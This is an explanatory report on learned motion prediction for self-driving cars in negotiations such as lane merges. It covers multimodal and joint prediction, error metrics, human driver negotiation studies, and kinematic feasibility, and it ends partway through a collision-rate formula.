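# Safety and reliability of learned motion prediction when self-driving cars negotiate with many road users

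## How a self-driving car predicts what other road users will do

A self-driving car has an automated driving system that does the whole driving task while it is switched on. To choose a path, the system needs to estimate where other road users will be, since a gap that is free now may have closed by the time the car gets there. This is called motion prediction. It predicts the movements of nearby road users (drivers with their vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians) a few seconds ahead, usually with a model trained on recorded traffic.

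Much of traffic is easy to predict. A car on an open motorway mostly stays in its lane, and a car approaching a red light mostly stops. Prediction is harder when two road users want the same stretch of road. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines a traffic interaction as a situation in which at least two road users behave as they do partly because they may be "both intending to occupy the same region of space at the same time" within the next moments. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a driver passes without slowing or looking, this is not an interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted. Whether a situation counts as an interaction also depends on who is watching, because nobody can observe an intention directly. A driver who notices a pedestrian absorbed in a phone may think the conflict obvious while the pedestrian is unaware of it.

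In a negotiation, rules alone do not decide who goes first, so road users settle it by reacting to each other. Human drivers also misjudge each other. Markkula and colleagues cite crash research in which one driver's mistaken assumption that another would yield was a key factor in fatal intersection crashes.

A merge at a lane closure shows why prediction is difficult. Roadworks close the self-driving car's lane 50 metres ahead. Traffic in the next lane is moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), and the only gap within reach is 10 metres long, between a lorry keeping a steady speed and a human-driven car behind it. If the human driver brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the gap grows to 14.5 metres in three seconds. If the driver accelerates at the same rate, the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres, hardly more than the length of a car. Both actions are ordinary, and at the start they differ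 only by slight pressure on a pedal.

### One cycle of the software

Most systems divide the work among modules that run in sequence, many times a second. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Prediction comes between perception and planning in this sequence and overlaps considerably with planning.

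Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, and tracking software links each object to its earlier positions, so the human driver's car at the lane closure becomes one object with a history. The prediction model uses these histories to compute where each road user may go. The planner then compares possible paths for the self-driving car and picks one that makes progress, is comfortable and stays clear of the predicted positions. Control software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. By then new sensor data have arrived and the cycle starts again, so a prediction that the driver will yield can change within a fraction of a second if the driver's car begins to speed up.

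### Inputs, outputs and the need for several modes

Motion prediction models take fairly similar inputs. For example, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at the robotaxi company Waymo. Its inputs include each road user's past positions, headings and speeds, and the size of the box that encloses the body or vehicle. They also include the map, as short line segments labelled by type, and the recent states of traffic lights. Inputs like these leave out a hand wave or a glance unless it shows up in how the person moves.

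For each road user, the model outputs a small set of trajectories (paths with times attached), each with a probability or confidence score. Public datasets have set the usual time spans. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) lists three large ones, all sampled ten times a second. Argoverse 1 provides two seconds of history, from which the model predicts the next three. Its successor, Argoverse 2, has about 250,000 scenes with five seconds of history and six of future, and the Waymo Open dataset has about 576,000 scenes with roughly one second of history and eight of future.

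Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, call it unrealistic to predict a single trajectory without knowing what the road user intends. In the lane closure example, a driver who yields moves 10.5 metres in three seconds, and a driver who closes the gap moves 19.5 metres. A model that had to give one answer and kept its average error low would predict about 15 metres. That matches a driver who holds a steady speed and keeps the 10-metre gap ahead unchanged, but the driver is likely to either yield or close the gap. Yielding and going first are two modes, or distinct kinds of future, and the planner needs to receive both.

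A self-driving car also needs to know which possible futures are more likely. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that a long list of improbable futures without a meaningful ranking can make the car brake abruptly in normal situations, which is uncomfortable and can be unsafe.

### Training on recorded traffic

Before large datasets existed, programs either extrapolated a road user's current motion or guessed a manoeuvre from a hand-written list and computed a matching path. Extrapolation is reliable only over short horizons, Yao notes, and the manoeuvre lists were hard to tune for dense city streets. Neither method captured much of how road users affect one another.

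Developers train learned models on recordings of road users. They cut each recording at some moment, give the model what came before, and compare its prediction with what the road users did next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference, and this is repeated over a very large number of scenes.

Each recording shows only one future. It shows whether the driver at the lane closure yielded, but not what else could have happened. If training pulled every candidate trajectory towards the recorded one, the candidates would become nearly identical, which is a form of mode collapse (the failure to predict a mode that is still possible). Many developers therefore use a winner-take-all rule. For each scene, training corrects only the candidate closest to the recording and raises its probability, so the other candidates can represent other futures.

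The rule keeps the candidates diverse but makes their probabilities less reliable. Wu and colleagues show that it behaves much like K-means clustering, a standard method that divides data points among a fixed number of centres by assigning each point to the nearest one. When there are more centres than real manoeuvres, several centres share a single manoeuvre and split its probability. Several widely used models start with 64 candidates and later cut them to five or six. Suppose the model spreads a 40% chance that the driver closes the gap over twenty similar candidates at 2% each, and a 60% chance that the driver yields over three candidates at 20% each. Keeping the five most probable candidates retains all three that yield but only two that close the gap. After the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the chance of closing the gap is about 6% instead of 40%.

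Wu and colleagues propose repairs that need no retraining, such as merging neighbouring candidates and adding their probabilities. In their tests on three models trained in this way, the repairs improved the final forecasts. The repairs cannot add a manoeuvre missing from the original candidates.

### Separate and joint prediction

So far we have considered each road user separately. Now a van is also in the closing lane, ahead of the self-driving car and heading for the same gap. Suppose that in half of such cases the van goes first and the driver in the open lane yields, and in the other half the driver closes the gap and the van waits.

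Separate prediction, which the literature calls marginal prediction, treats each road user alone. It would give a probability of one half that the van enters and one half that the driver closes the gap. Both probabilities are correct, but the output does not show how the two events are related. A planner that multiplied the two probabilities would assign one quarter to a collision, in which the van enters while the driver closes the gap, and another quarter to both waiting. A joint prediction assigns probabilities to whole futures. It would give one half to the van going first while the driver yields, and one half to the driver going first while the van waits.

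*From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same fault with a model that predicts two cars separately and has both crossing an intersection at the same moment. A self-driving car that plans around such predictions may brake harder than necessary, drive very timidly, or carry out an unsafe plan based on false assumptions. The paper compares three ways to produce joint predictions. The first recombines separate predictions afterwards and keeps the combinations with the highest product of confidence scores, although that product still treats the road users as independent. The second changes the training so that the winner-take-all rule picks the best whole scene instead of the best trajectory for each road user. The third trains a generative model, from which each random draw gives one complete future for all road users.

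### Measuring the error

Researchers score predictions against what the road users in the recording did. Let $y_t$ be a road user's recorded position at time step $t$, and $\hat{y}^k_t$ the position in the $k$-th of $K$ predicted trajectories, with $T$ steps in all. The two standard measures are

$$\text{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^k_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat{y}^k_T-y_T\rVert .$$

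The minimum average displacement error is the mean distance between the recorded trajectory and the closest of the $K$ predicted trajectories. The minimum final displacement error uses only the last position. Benchmarks commonly use $K=6$.

Suppose a model predicts two trajectories for the human driver at the lane closure, and in the recording the driver closed the gap a little more slowly than predicted. Distances are in metres along the lane.

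| Time | Recorded position | "Yields" | Error | "Closes the gap" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 s | 11.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 s | 18.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |

The average error is 4.0 metres for yielding and 0.67 metres for closing the gap, so the minimum average displacement error is 0.67 metres. The minimum final displacement error is 1.5 metres.

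The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the $K$ predictions came close enough, and the definition of "close enough" varies. Argoverse 2 allows an error of up to 2 metres in any direction, so this prediction would be a hit. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a public contest, sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel, and tightens them for slow road users. Three seconds ahead, the limit along the direction of travel is 2 metres before this adjustment, but about 1.4 metres for a car that starts at 5 metres per second, so the same prediction would be a miss.

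For joint predictions, the minimum applies to the whole scene, so the same predicted future has to fit every road user under test. A model cannot be scored on the van's trajectory from one future and the driver's from another.

Both displacement errors are calculated from the best candidate alone, regardless of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the errors would be the same if the model had given the yielding trajectory a 95% probability, but a planner relying on that probability would have steered into a closing gap. Waymo's contest partly corrects for this by ranking entries by soft mean average precision, which rewards a model for giving its highest confidence to a prediction that matches what happened. Displacement errors can also fail to reflect the outcome that matters most in a negotiation. Hugenholtz and colleagues show an intersection where two predictions have similar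 average final errors, but only one has the correct car passing first.

A predicted trajectory can have a small error and still be infeasible, meaning that it could not happen. It may break the laws of physics, for instance by turning more tightly than a car can steer at that speed. It may collide with the trajectory that the model predicts for another road user, as when the van and the driver are both predicted to take the same gap. Or it may depend on cooperation that will not come, as when the model predicts that the human driver will brake to let the self-driving car in, but the driver has no intention of doing so.

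### Prediction models in 2025 and 2026

Ullrich and colleagues report that joint predictions with several modes are now widely used. Most leading models are built on attention, the mechanism behind large language models. Attention updates the numerical description of each road user with weighted information from the other road users and the map.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts six possible futures in a set order. The computation for each future can use the earlier ones, which discourages near-copies. The model takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, fast enough for driving. A version of it won Waymo's 2025 interaction contest, which required jointly predicting the next eight seconds for two interacting road users from one second of history. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contests for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

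The winning entry had a minimum average displacement error of 0.77 metres, a minimum final displacement error of 1.69 metres and a miss rate of 37.8%, averaged over checks at three, five and eight seconds. A miss means that none of its six predicted futures was close to what both road users did. The miss rate was 28% for pairs of vehicles and 49% for pairs that included a cyclist. On Waymo's separate task of predicting one road user at a time, a related model by Zhou and colleagues had a miss rate of 12%. Two independent 12% chances of a miss would combine to about 23%, so the need to get both road users right explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest probably arises because Waymo selected the pairs for interesting behaviour.

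Other models predict the future step by step. The model by Baniodeh and colleagues treats driving somewhat like text, dividing motion into small standard moves called tokens. At each step, it computes probabilities for the next move of each of eight road users, based on what all eight have done so far. The eight moves within a step are independent, but the road users still affect one another because each prediction takes into account the others' previous moves. Sampling many such sequences and grouping similar ones produces the modes.

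Waymo's *Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained on 447,000 hours of driving, with five seconds of history and eleven of future. Its training error fell predictably as the researchers added computing power, and a version with about 30 million parameters covered the possible futures more realistically than one with about a million. All the recordings came from cars with a human safety driver in control, so any reactions they contain are to a car that a person was driving.

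Companies publish less about what runs in their cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "World Decoder" that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the self-driving car, along with signals for checking those trajectories. Slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) by Tsui, Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, show that this decoder receives processed sensor data as well as the list of objects, so the deployed system receives more than past tracks and a map.

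Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving decisions, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Such a network does not need a separate prediction step, but Yao observes that the competitive end-to-end systems in the research literature typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

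## What human drivers do when they negotiate, and what prediction models leave out

Suppose a person is driving the car in the closing lane. This merging driver first judges whether the 10-metre gap is long enough and likely to stay open, then matches the speed of the next lane and drifts towards the line. The drift shows the driver behind the gap that the merging driver wants to move over. The merging driver does so if the other driver eases off, but drops back and waits for another gap if the other driver speeds up.

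The other driver's response is hard to read at first. One second after that driver begins to brake gently, a 10-metre gap has grown to 10.5 metres, whereas accelerating at the same rate would have shrunk it to 9.5. The merging driver must either act on that one-metre difference or wait for clearer evidence as the merging lane runs out.

In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) describe small movements like these as implicit communication, as distinct from explicit signals such as the horn and indicators. They point out that most driver models leave this exchange out, because the modelled driver responds to another car that never responds back. That is a fair simplification when one car follows another, but in a merge each driver influences the other.

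### Judging a gap

Psychologists often describe the decision to take a gap with evidence accumulation models. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence over time and acts once there is enough of it. The standard form is

$$dD = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $D$ is the evidence gathered so far, $v$ is the average rate at which it builds up, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. Take a driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. The driver goes when $D$ reaches an upper boundary and decides to wait when it reaches a lower one. The rate $v$ depends on how far away the oncoming car is and how soon it will arrive, so it changes as the car approaches. Because of the noise, the same driver may take a gap on one occasion and refuse an identical gap on another, and may take more or less time to decide.

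*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. In one experiment on turning across traffic, a simple version of the model matched which gaps drivers accepted. To match how long drivers took to decide, the researchers also had to let the boundaries narrow as the oncoming car approached, as if drivers settled for less evidence under time pressure. In a later experiment, the oncoming car sped up or slowed down while drivers were deciding. Narrowing the boundaries did not improve the model's fit in that case, but adding a bias towards going did. Studies of overtaking found a similar bias, which grew with the driver's own speed.

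The review supports the general idea of evidence accumulation more than any particular model of it. Several comparisons suggest that accumulated evidence explains the timing of responses better than a fixed reaction time or a fixed threshold. But when researchers reused one accumulation model on new pedestrian crossings without refitting it, a simpler threshold model matched the data in more conditions. Most of the 28 publications did not test their models beyond the data used to fit them, and 23 share at least one author with the review.

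### Signals and tacit bargains

The meaning of an explicit signal, like that of a small change in speed, depends on the situation. *Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2018) describes a driver who has to cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while another car approaches slowly. The approaching car starts to indicate left. If the only turning is beside the obstruction, the approaching driver apparently means to use the stretch of road that both cars need, and the first driver should wait. If the approaching car will reach a small driveway before that point, the same signal may mean that it will turn off early and leave the way clear.

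Flashed headlights are just as ambiguous. They can mean "go ahead" or "stay back", and how drivers read them may depend on local custom and whether the car is slowing. In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater adds that a flash can also be a greeting, a warning about a fault on the other car, or an expression of anger.

In such a case, what each driver does depends on what they expect the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of them, and so on without end. A driver therefore cannot resolve it just by treating the other car as a moving object and predicting its path. Chater and colleagues suggest that people escape this circle through "virtual bargaining", in which each driver works out what the two would agree if they could talk, then acts on that agreement. For example, when two cars meet on a narrow lane and one has a passing place just behind it, both drivers can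 see that this car should reverse.

The theory works best when one agreement is obviously better than the others. Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues note in *Coordination in Dynamic Interactions by Converging on Tacitly Agreed Joint Plans* that there are very often several equivalent agreements. Two drivers who reach a merge point side by side would both be happy with either order, but they still have to pick the same one. Chater and colleagues propose the theory as a research programme and report no driving experiment of their own.

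### Two drivers in linked simulators

Recordings of real traffic are a poor way to study how drivers decide who goes first, because researchers can't control where the cars start. Cameras on drones or tall buildings also capture only positions, so researchers have to reconstruct speeds and accelerations. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) therefore had nine pairs of people interact in linked driving simulators.

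Each participant saw both cars from above on a display and controlled one of them with an accelerator and a brake, but could not steer. The cars travelled at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h) through a tunnel, where the participants could watch but not act, and then had 50 metres to the point where the two lanes merged. Neither car had priority. The researchers told participants to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and made the pair wait 20 seconds after a crash. A screen blocked the participants' view of each other and they wore headphones playing music, so they could communicate only through their cars' movements. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds to create 11 conditions, all of which would end in a crash if neither driver acted. Each pair drove each condition ten times, for a total of 990 trials.

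Only 28 trials, or 2.8%, ended in a collision. The starting positions and speeds largely decided who went first. Let $P$ be the probability that the driver on the left goes first, $h$ the lead in metres that this driver would have at the merge point if both kept their speed, and $\Delta v$ the left driver's speed advantage in metres per second. The fitted relationship was

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -0.32 + 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v .$$

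With a projected lead of 4 metres and equal speeds, the left driver goes first about 99% of the time. If the left driver is also 0.8 metres per second faster, the figure falls to about 82%. For a given projected lead, the faster car starts further back, so for most of the approach it has a smaller lead or is behind. In five of the ten conditions that gave one driver an advantage, every pair of drivers went in the same order in every trial that did not end in a crash.

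When neither driver had an advantage, each went first about half the time, and these conflicts took longest to resolve. Even then, many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they left the tunnel, and in most trials the two drivers' first moves were compatible. Evidently, the drivers had formed matching ideas about who would go first while they were still only watching.

The drivers also chose a level of acceleration, held it, and changed it abruptly when something prompted a new decision. Many driver models assume that people constantly optimise some mixture of speed, comfort and safety, which would produce smoother changes in acceleration. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. A car's recent acceleration is therefore useful for prediction until the driver's next decision, when it can suddenly become misleading.

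The experiment was much simpler than a real merge. Participants saw the road from above, which probably made speeds easier to judge. Each participant also met the same opponent 110 times and could learn that person's habits.

### A model based on communication and risk

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) models both drivers together to explain these results. Each simulated driver has a plan for the next few seconds, chosen for speed and comfort, and reveals it by carrying it out. The driver uses the other car's movements to form a belief about where that car could be at each later moment. This belief is less certain if the other car has behaved inconsistently. The driver then estimates the probability that the two cars will collide, and replans if this perceived risk exceeds a personal upper threshold. The driver also replans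 to return to normal driving once the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for a certain time.

If both drivers put the risk at 40%, one with an upper threshold of 30% brakes, while one with an upper threshold of 60% carries on. The braking lowers the risk for both, so the second driver never needs to act. The model therefore produces pairs in which one driver makes nearly all the adjustments needed to avoid a crash, as happened in some of the real pairs.

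In 990 simulated trials, the model produced 29 collisions, against 28 in the experiment, and left gaps that were on average 0.3 metres larger. It also produced misunderstandings. In two trials of one condition, a simulated driver accelerated and then braked, but the other had already responded by braking too, and the first driver had to stop completely. Real participants sometimes changed their minds similarly but never stopped completely.

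The researchers had fitted each driver's thresholds to the same experiment and chosen ten further settings by hand, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Trying the model in other situations is a stronger test. *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) extended it to a car joining a single-lane highway with one other car on it. Mohammad and Zgonnikov later wrote that the approach generalised well to realistic scenarios, though they were judging their own work.

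### Whether learned models reproduce human patterns

A motion prediction model could learn these patterns from recordings without a built-in theory of drivers, but a low average error may not show that it has. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2023) checked whether three models had learned them. The models were trained on recordings from two American highways, the US-101 and the more congested I-80, and predicted the next five seconds of motion from the previous three.

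The researchers looked for three patterns. At a merge, the car that would arrive clearly earlier should go first. Drivers already on the highway should sometimes change lanes to make room for a merging car, especially when the two would arrive within a second of each other. And drivers catching up with a slower vehicle should move into a faster lane.

CSP-LSTM is a neural network that learns from the tracks of nearby cars. IPBT generates candidate paths from the map and adjusts them when predicted paths collide. BIP-KM estimates each driver's goal by comparing the car's past motion with physically possible routes, and does not account for other cars.

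| | CSP-LSTM | IPBT | BIP-KM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error at 5 s | 4.5 m | 5.6 m | 6.2 m |
| Earlier car merges first | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Lane changes to make room | Very few | Partly, best on the I-80 | Partly |
| Lane changes to pass, US-101 | Largely reproduced | Pattern missed | Largely reproduced |
| Lane changes to pass, I-80 | Only 1 s ahead | Only 1 s ahead | Only 1 s ahead, and too frequent |

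All three models passed the first test almost perfectly, including BIP-KM, which does not take other cars into account. A model can therefore pass this test without representing any negotiation. CSP-LSTM had the lowest error but predicted the fewest lane changes to make room. Most drivers stay in their lane, so a model that nearly always predicts this is rarely far wrong. The researchers also counted how often a predicted car came within 0.3 metres of another vehicle. In general, this happened more often in the predictions than in the recordings, and no model predicted driving as cautious as that of the real drivers.

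The evidence on courtesy is thinner than the rest. Drivers changed lanes significantly more often before a conflict in only one of ten comparisons, on one highway and over one of the five time windows (p = 0.037), and that result could be chance. The study also scored only each model's most likely trajectory, so a model that gave a lane change a 40% probability would count as having missed it. All three models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Average error is still a weak measure, though. In 2025 tests of joint prediction by Hugenholtz and colleagues, the learned model with the best joint displacement error did not score best on measures of the interaction itself.

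Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) ran a similar check on language models in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*. They had two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive both cars in Siebinga's merging task without any training on it. Like people, both models tended to let the car with the larger projected lead go first and kept acceleration steady between decisions. Neither reproduced the effect of relative speed seen in human drivers. Gemini crashed in 25% of trials even though its average gap was almost exactly the same as people's, so comparing average gaps alone would have missed the crashes. The o3 model never crashed, but its gaps were more than twice as large as the human ones.

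Older, hand-written rules can still do better than learned models in some respects. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares models that drive simulated cars on a highway. The three learned models crashed and left the road considerably more often than three rule-based models, including the widely used intelligent driver model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead.

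### Why some behaviour goes unmodelled

Models fail to predict some behaviour because their inputs leave out the cues that signal it, such as glances and waves. These cues can be measured. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses recordings of pairs of drivers in virtual reality at an unsigned crossroads with no clear right of way. The simulator logged head and hand positions about 18 times a second, along with the pedals and steering. It is less clear how much such cues would add, since Siebinga's participants could not see or hear each other and still avoided a collision in 97% of trials.

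Prediction is also difficult because drivers' aims are hidden. In Chater's example, only the approaching driver knows which turning to take. Siebinga's doctoral thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (2024), compared similar scenes from a German highway and found that drivers coming up behind a slower car sometimes braked and sometimes changed lanes. Those who braked did so by different amounts. A model can handle this by predicting several possible behaviours with sensible probabilities. It leaves out a real option only when it gives that option almost no probability.

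Differences in drivers' temperament are easy to exaggerate. Another research group had labelled highway drivers "rude" if they passed a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in. Siebinga and colleagues object that starting positions and speeds may explain much of the difference, since in most of their conditions the same car went first in nearly all pairs.

Rare situations give a model little to learn from, even when drivers respond in a normal way, such as by pulling aside for a siren. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests existing models on generated scenes in which traffic makes way for an emergency vehicle. The best learned model had an average displacement error of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for a method that uses no knowledge of traffic and assumes every vehicle keeps its current velocity. Part of the gap may come from testing the models on unfamiliar roads and data, as some had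 been trained on highway traffic and others on city streets.

Some models cannot predict certain kinds of rule-breaking because of how they are designed. BIP-KM builds its candidate paths by following the lanes on the map, so it has no candidate for a driver who goes the wrong way or uses the hard shoulder to pass a queue, and more training data would not change this. A model that generates positions freely can in principle produce such paths, but it may underestimate their probability if its training data contain few examples.

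People may behave differently towards a self-driving car. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which one style of automated car never yielded. It typically crossed the intersection before the human driver, even when the human had right of way. A model trained on encounters between human drivers would have few examples of this behaviour. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) says that knowledge of the subject is still limited. Most simulator studies use an "automated" car that follows a fixed programme and does not react to the participant, while videos of real self-driving cars lack detail about how each encounter developed and what the human driver thought.

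### How far better data and cognitive models could help

In his Warwick article, Chater doubted that machine learning could cope with the endless variety of traffic negotiations, and suggested giving self-driving cars their own roads and lanes. Robotaxis have since begun to work in ordinary city traffic, and larger models trained on more driving make better predictions. Much human negotiation is also probably learnable. In the merging experiment, a few measures of the cars' positions and speeds were enough to predict the order in which they merged in most conditions, without any information about the drivers.

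Cognitive models could help where recordings are scarce, because they represent human limits that apply across situations, such as imprecise judgement of speed or the effort of changing pace. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) trained simulated pedestrians and drivers by trial and error, with and without such limits. The version with both visual and motor limits came closest to real trajectories. Without the motor limits, simulated pedestrians could dash across without penalty, and the vehicle never went first. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), argues that models of attention and memory can also predict the mistakes people make when they are overloaded or distracted. A self-driving car has to handle those mistakes safely, but ordinary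 driving data contain few of them.

So far, the support comes mainly from simple encounters between two road users, and often from the same data used to build the model. Good results in one setting also do not guarantee good results in another. Siebinga's thesis tested a driver model that infers what drivers value from how they drive. Other researchers had used the model successfully in simulation, but it generalised poorly to real highway traffic.

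Some uncertainty may remain however good the models become. When Siebinga's drivers were equally far from the merge point and travelling at the same speed, the two merge orders were about equally common, and the same pair could merge in a different order from one trial to the next. In such a balanced encounter, an accurate model has to predict both outcomes until one driver makes a move.

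## Predicted paths that are physically impossible or collide with each other

Predicting both outcomes of a merge helps a planner little if the predicted trajectories are physically impossible or collide with each other.

### Paths that break physics

Many prediction networks output positions directly, usually ten per second, without any constraint that makes each position physically reachable from the last. Training moves each predicted position closer to the recorded one, and downstream software calculates speed, heading and acceleration from the differences between positions.

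The unicycle model offers a simple check. It describes a vehicle by its position $(x, y)$, heading $\psi$ and speed $v$, which change over time as follows:

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi,\qquad \dot\psi = v\kappa,\qquad \dot v = a .$$

The inputs are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is the change of heading per metre travelled, or one divided by the turning radius. Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, adopt well-established vehicle limits. They cap speeding up and braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road, and curvature at 0.3 per metre in either direction, which is a minimum turning radius of 3.3 metres.

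Suppose a model predicts this path for the human driver at the lane closure, who is travelling at 5 metres per second:

| Time (s) | Forward (m) | Sideways (m) | Speed over the last step (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Curvature (per m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | | | |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 5.0 | | |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 5.5 | +5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 4.5 | −10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 5.1 | +6 | 0.39 |

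The third step exceeds the braking limit. In the fourth, the heading changes by 0.197 radians (about 11 degrees) within 0.51 metres, a curvature of 0.39 per metre, which exceeds the turning limit. Yet the path is never more than 10 centimetres from that of a car driving straight at a steady speed. If the driver did exactly that, the average displacement error would be less than 4 centimetres.

Small errors have this effect because acceleration is calculated from changes in velocity, which are themselves calculated from changes in position. Moving one point forward by $e$ metres changes the acceleration computed there by $2e/\Delta t^2$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between points. At ten points a second this is $200e$, so an error of 4 centimetres changes the acceleration by 8 m/s², which is enough to reach the limit.

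Baden and colleagues counted how often trajectories broke physical limits on Argoverse 2, using HPTR, an attention-based prediction model from 2023. In the official version of HPTR, 87.7% of predicted trajectories broke a limit in at least one of their 60 steps, though only 17.3% of the individual steps did. Of the recorded trajectories, 27.0% also broke a limit at least once, and some contained vehicle accelerations as high as 202 metres per second squared, about twenty times that of gravity. These violations come from tracking noise, which Baden and colleagues think the network probably learns to reproduce.

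The jitter still matters because a planner needs each vehicle's heading to calculate the ground it will cover. For a car 4.8 metres long, a 10-degree heading error shifts the predicted position of the middle of the front bumper sideways by about 40 centimetres. Headings computed from positions are least reliable when a vehicle is barely moving, which is often the case while drivers are settling who goes first.

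### Predicting the controls instead of the positions

Cui, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division introduced the usual remedy for physically impossible paths in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019). Their network predicts an acceleration and a steering angle for each tenth of a second. The software clips these to limits of 8 metres per second squared and 45 degrees, and a motion model then computes the vehicle's next position, heading and speed, which become the starting point for the next step. Training doesn't require a record of drivers' pedal and steering inputs, because the optimisation procedure can trace an error in position back through the motion model's equations to the controls that produced it.

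The motion model here is the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one. For a steering angle $\gamma$, and distances $l_f$ and $l_r$ from the vehicle's centre to its front and rear axles, the heading changes at the rate

$$\dot\psi=\frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta,\qquad \beta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\gamma\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the heading and the direction in which the centre is moving. With both distances at 1.4 metres and the steering at 45 degrees, the turning radius is about 3.1 metres, so the model cannot produce a tighter turn.

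Cui and colleagues compared predictions with and without a motion model on 240 hours of driving in American cities. When the network output positions freely, 26.0% of its most probable trajectories turned too tightly at some point, compared with zero when it used the motion model. The average position error six seconds ahead barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.21 metres, while the heading error fell from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees. A recurrent network, which could in theory have learned the same equations from the data, still produced 22.9% infeasible trajectories.

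Baden and colleagues added a similar layer to HPTR, using the unicycle model for vehicles and cyclists. Pedestrians needed a different model because they can step sideways. The unicycle model reproduced recorded walks with an average error of 0.52 metres, while the error was close to zero with a model that limits only speed and acceleration. With these layers, the share of infeasible trajectories fell to zero.

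This time the remedy made predictions somewhat less accurate. With equal training, adding the motion layer alone raised the minimum average displacement error from 0.82 to 1.05 metres. Other changes and longer training brought it down to 0.90. Part of the loss arose because some of the recorded trajectories were themselves impossible. Even when the researchers chose the best permitted controls at each step to follow the recordings, an average error of 0.21 metres remained. Cui and colleagues may have avoided this loss because their tracker had already fitted the recordings to the same bicycle equations.

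A violation rate of zero means only that no trajectory broke the chosen limits. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) with a curvature of 0.3 per metre stays within both limits, but the turn requires a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa = 30$ metres per second squared, roughly three times what ordinary tyres can provide. Unicycle and bicycle models assume that tyres never slip, so they do not rule out such a turn.

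Training penalties discourage physically impossible motion but do not prevent it. The model in *PlanTRansformer* (2026) outputs positions directly and is penalized during training when they differ from the positions computed from its predicted heading and speed.

### Measuring collisions between predictions

Predicted paths can collide even when each vehicle's motion is realistic. In the earlier example, the van and the driver in the open lane both move into the gap in a quarter of futures when each is predicted separately.

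Casas, Gulino and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting*, proposed the scene collision rate to measure this. For $N$ road users and $S$ sampled futures, it is

$$\text{SCR}=\frac{1}{NS}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\!\Big(1,\sum_{j>i}\sum_{t}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{IoU}(b^t_{i,s},b^t_{j,s})>\varepsilon\big]\Big).$$

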